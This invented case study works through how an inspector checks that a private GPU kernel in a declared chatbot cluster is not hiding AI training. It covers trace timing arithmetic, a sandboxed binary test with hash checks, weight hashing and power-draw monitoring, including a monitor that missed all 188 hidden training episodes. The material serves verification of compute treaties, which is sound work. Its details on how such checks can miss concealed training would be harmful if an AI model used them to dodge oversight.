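In this invented case, a company declares that a cluster of 512 H100s only runs a chatbot. The chatbot's language model has 32 layers and represents each token by 4,096 numbers, which its SwiGLU blocks expand to 14,336. Each chip has its own copy of the model and generates answers for 32 users at a time. An inspector receives a ten-minute trace from eight of the chips, with a separate line for each kernel. The inspector recognizes every kernel name except `orion_k3`, a private kernel that takes 40 percent of the GPU time.

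The inspector starts with the trace. `orion_k3` runs once per layer, after a normalization kernel and before a library GEMM, and each launch lasts about 80 microseconds. It has 132 thread blocks, one for each of the chip's processors, so the launch dimensions reveal little. Its position suggests that it combines the gate and up projections with the activation. Those two weight matrices contain

2 × 4,096 × 14,336 ≈ 117 million weights

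or 235 MB in a 16-bit format. An H100 needs at least 70 microseconds to read that much, so 80 is plausible. The 32 launches take 2.56 of the 6.4 milliseconds that the model needs for each token, which accounts for the 40 percent.

But other kernels could take just as long. Adam moves 28 bytes per parameter, so in 80 microseconds it could update about 8 million parameters. That would be enough to train a small addition to each layer while the chatbot is running.

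The inspector therefore asks for the input shapes. The company runs one copy of the model for a minute with shape recording on and CUDA graphs off. The private kernel has its own PyTorch operator, which takes two arrays, one 32 × 4,096 and the other 4,096 × 28,672. The second array is the right size to hold the gate and up matrices side by side. These inputs don't match what a standard Adam kernel or a weight gradient calculation would take.

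The inspector skips the graphs, which would show `orion_k3` as a single step, and asks to test the binary. The company doesn't want the binary to leave the building because the kernel is faster than its competitors' versions. The two sides agree to use an isolated machine at the data center, with an H100 that the inspector supplies. The profiler on the serving chips records the kernel's hash and saves the inputs and outputs of 300 random launches, about 350 MB in total. The company adds the weight matrices and the binary, and an agreed program checks that:

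- the binary's hash matches the one from the serving chips;
- the binary reproduces the saved outputs, to within rounding error;
- ordinary PyTorch operators for SiLU(X·W_gate) ⊙ (X·W_up) give the same results;
- the kernel leaves the weight matrices unchanged.

The program reports only whether each check passed. The first check fails because the company's engineers copied the binary from a build server that was using a newer compiler than the one used for the serving chips. They find the older binary in a cache on one of those chips, and this time all four checks pass. If even 1 percent of the kernel's launches had done something else, the test would have had a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them.

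The inspector now knows what `orion_k3` does, but the chatbot's answers could still be going into a reinforcement learning run on another cluster. The company lets the monitoring software hash the model's weights every hour for a week. The hashes stay the same, so the chips aren't receiving the frequent weight updates that such a run would normally send. Stored answers could still become training data later, so the inspector also asks the company to declare where it sends the answers.

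For routine monitoring, the inspector records the chips' electric current during this verified work, as in Kimpson's experiment. The inspector then has the company run a short, declared training job to check that the monitor raises an alarm. A monitor that raises no alarms may be failing to detect training. In one of Kimpson's tests, a badly calibrated monitor raised no false alarms but missed all 188 episodes of hidden training.

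The company never had to show its source code. If it had refused to let the inspector test the binary, the inspector could have requested a supervised rebuild next, with the source staying on the isolated machine. If it had refused that too, it might have had to switch off its chips, because the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires this when the technical body can't get enough assurance about what chips are doing.
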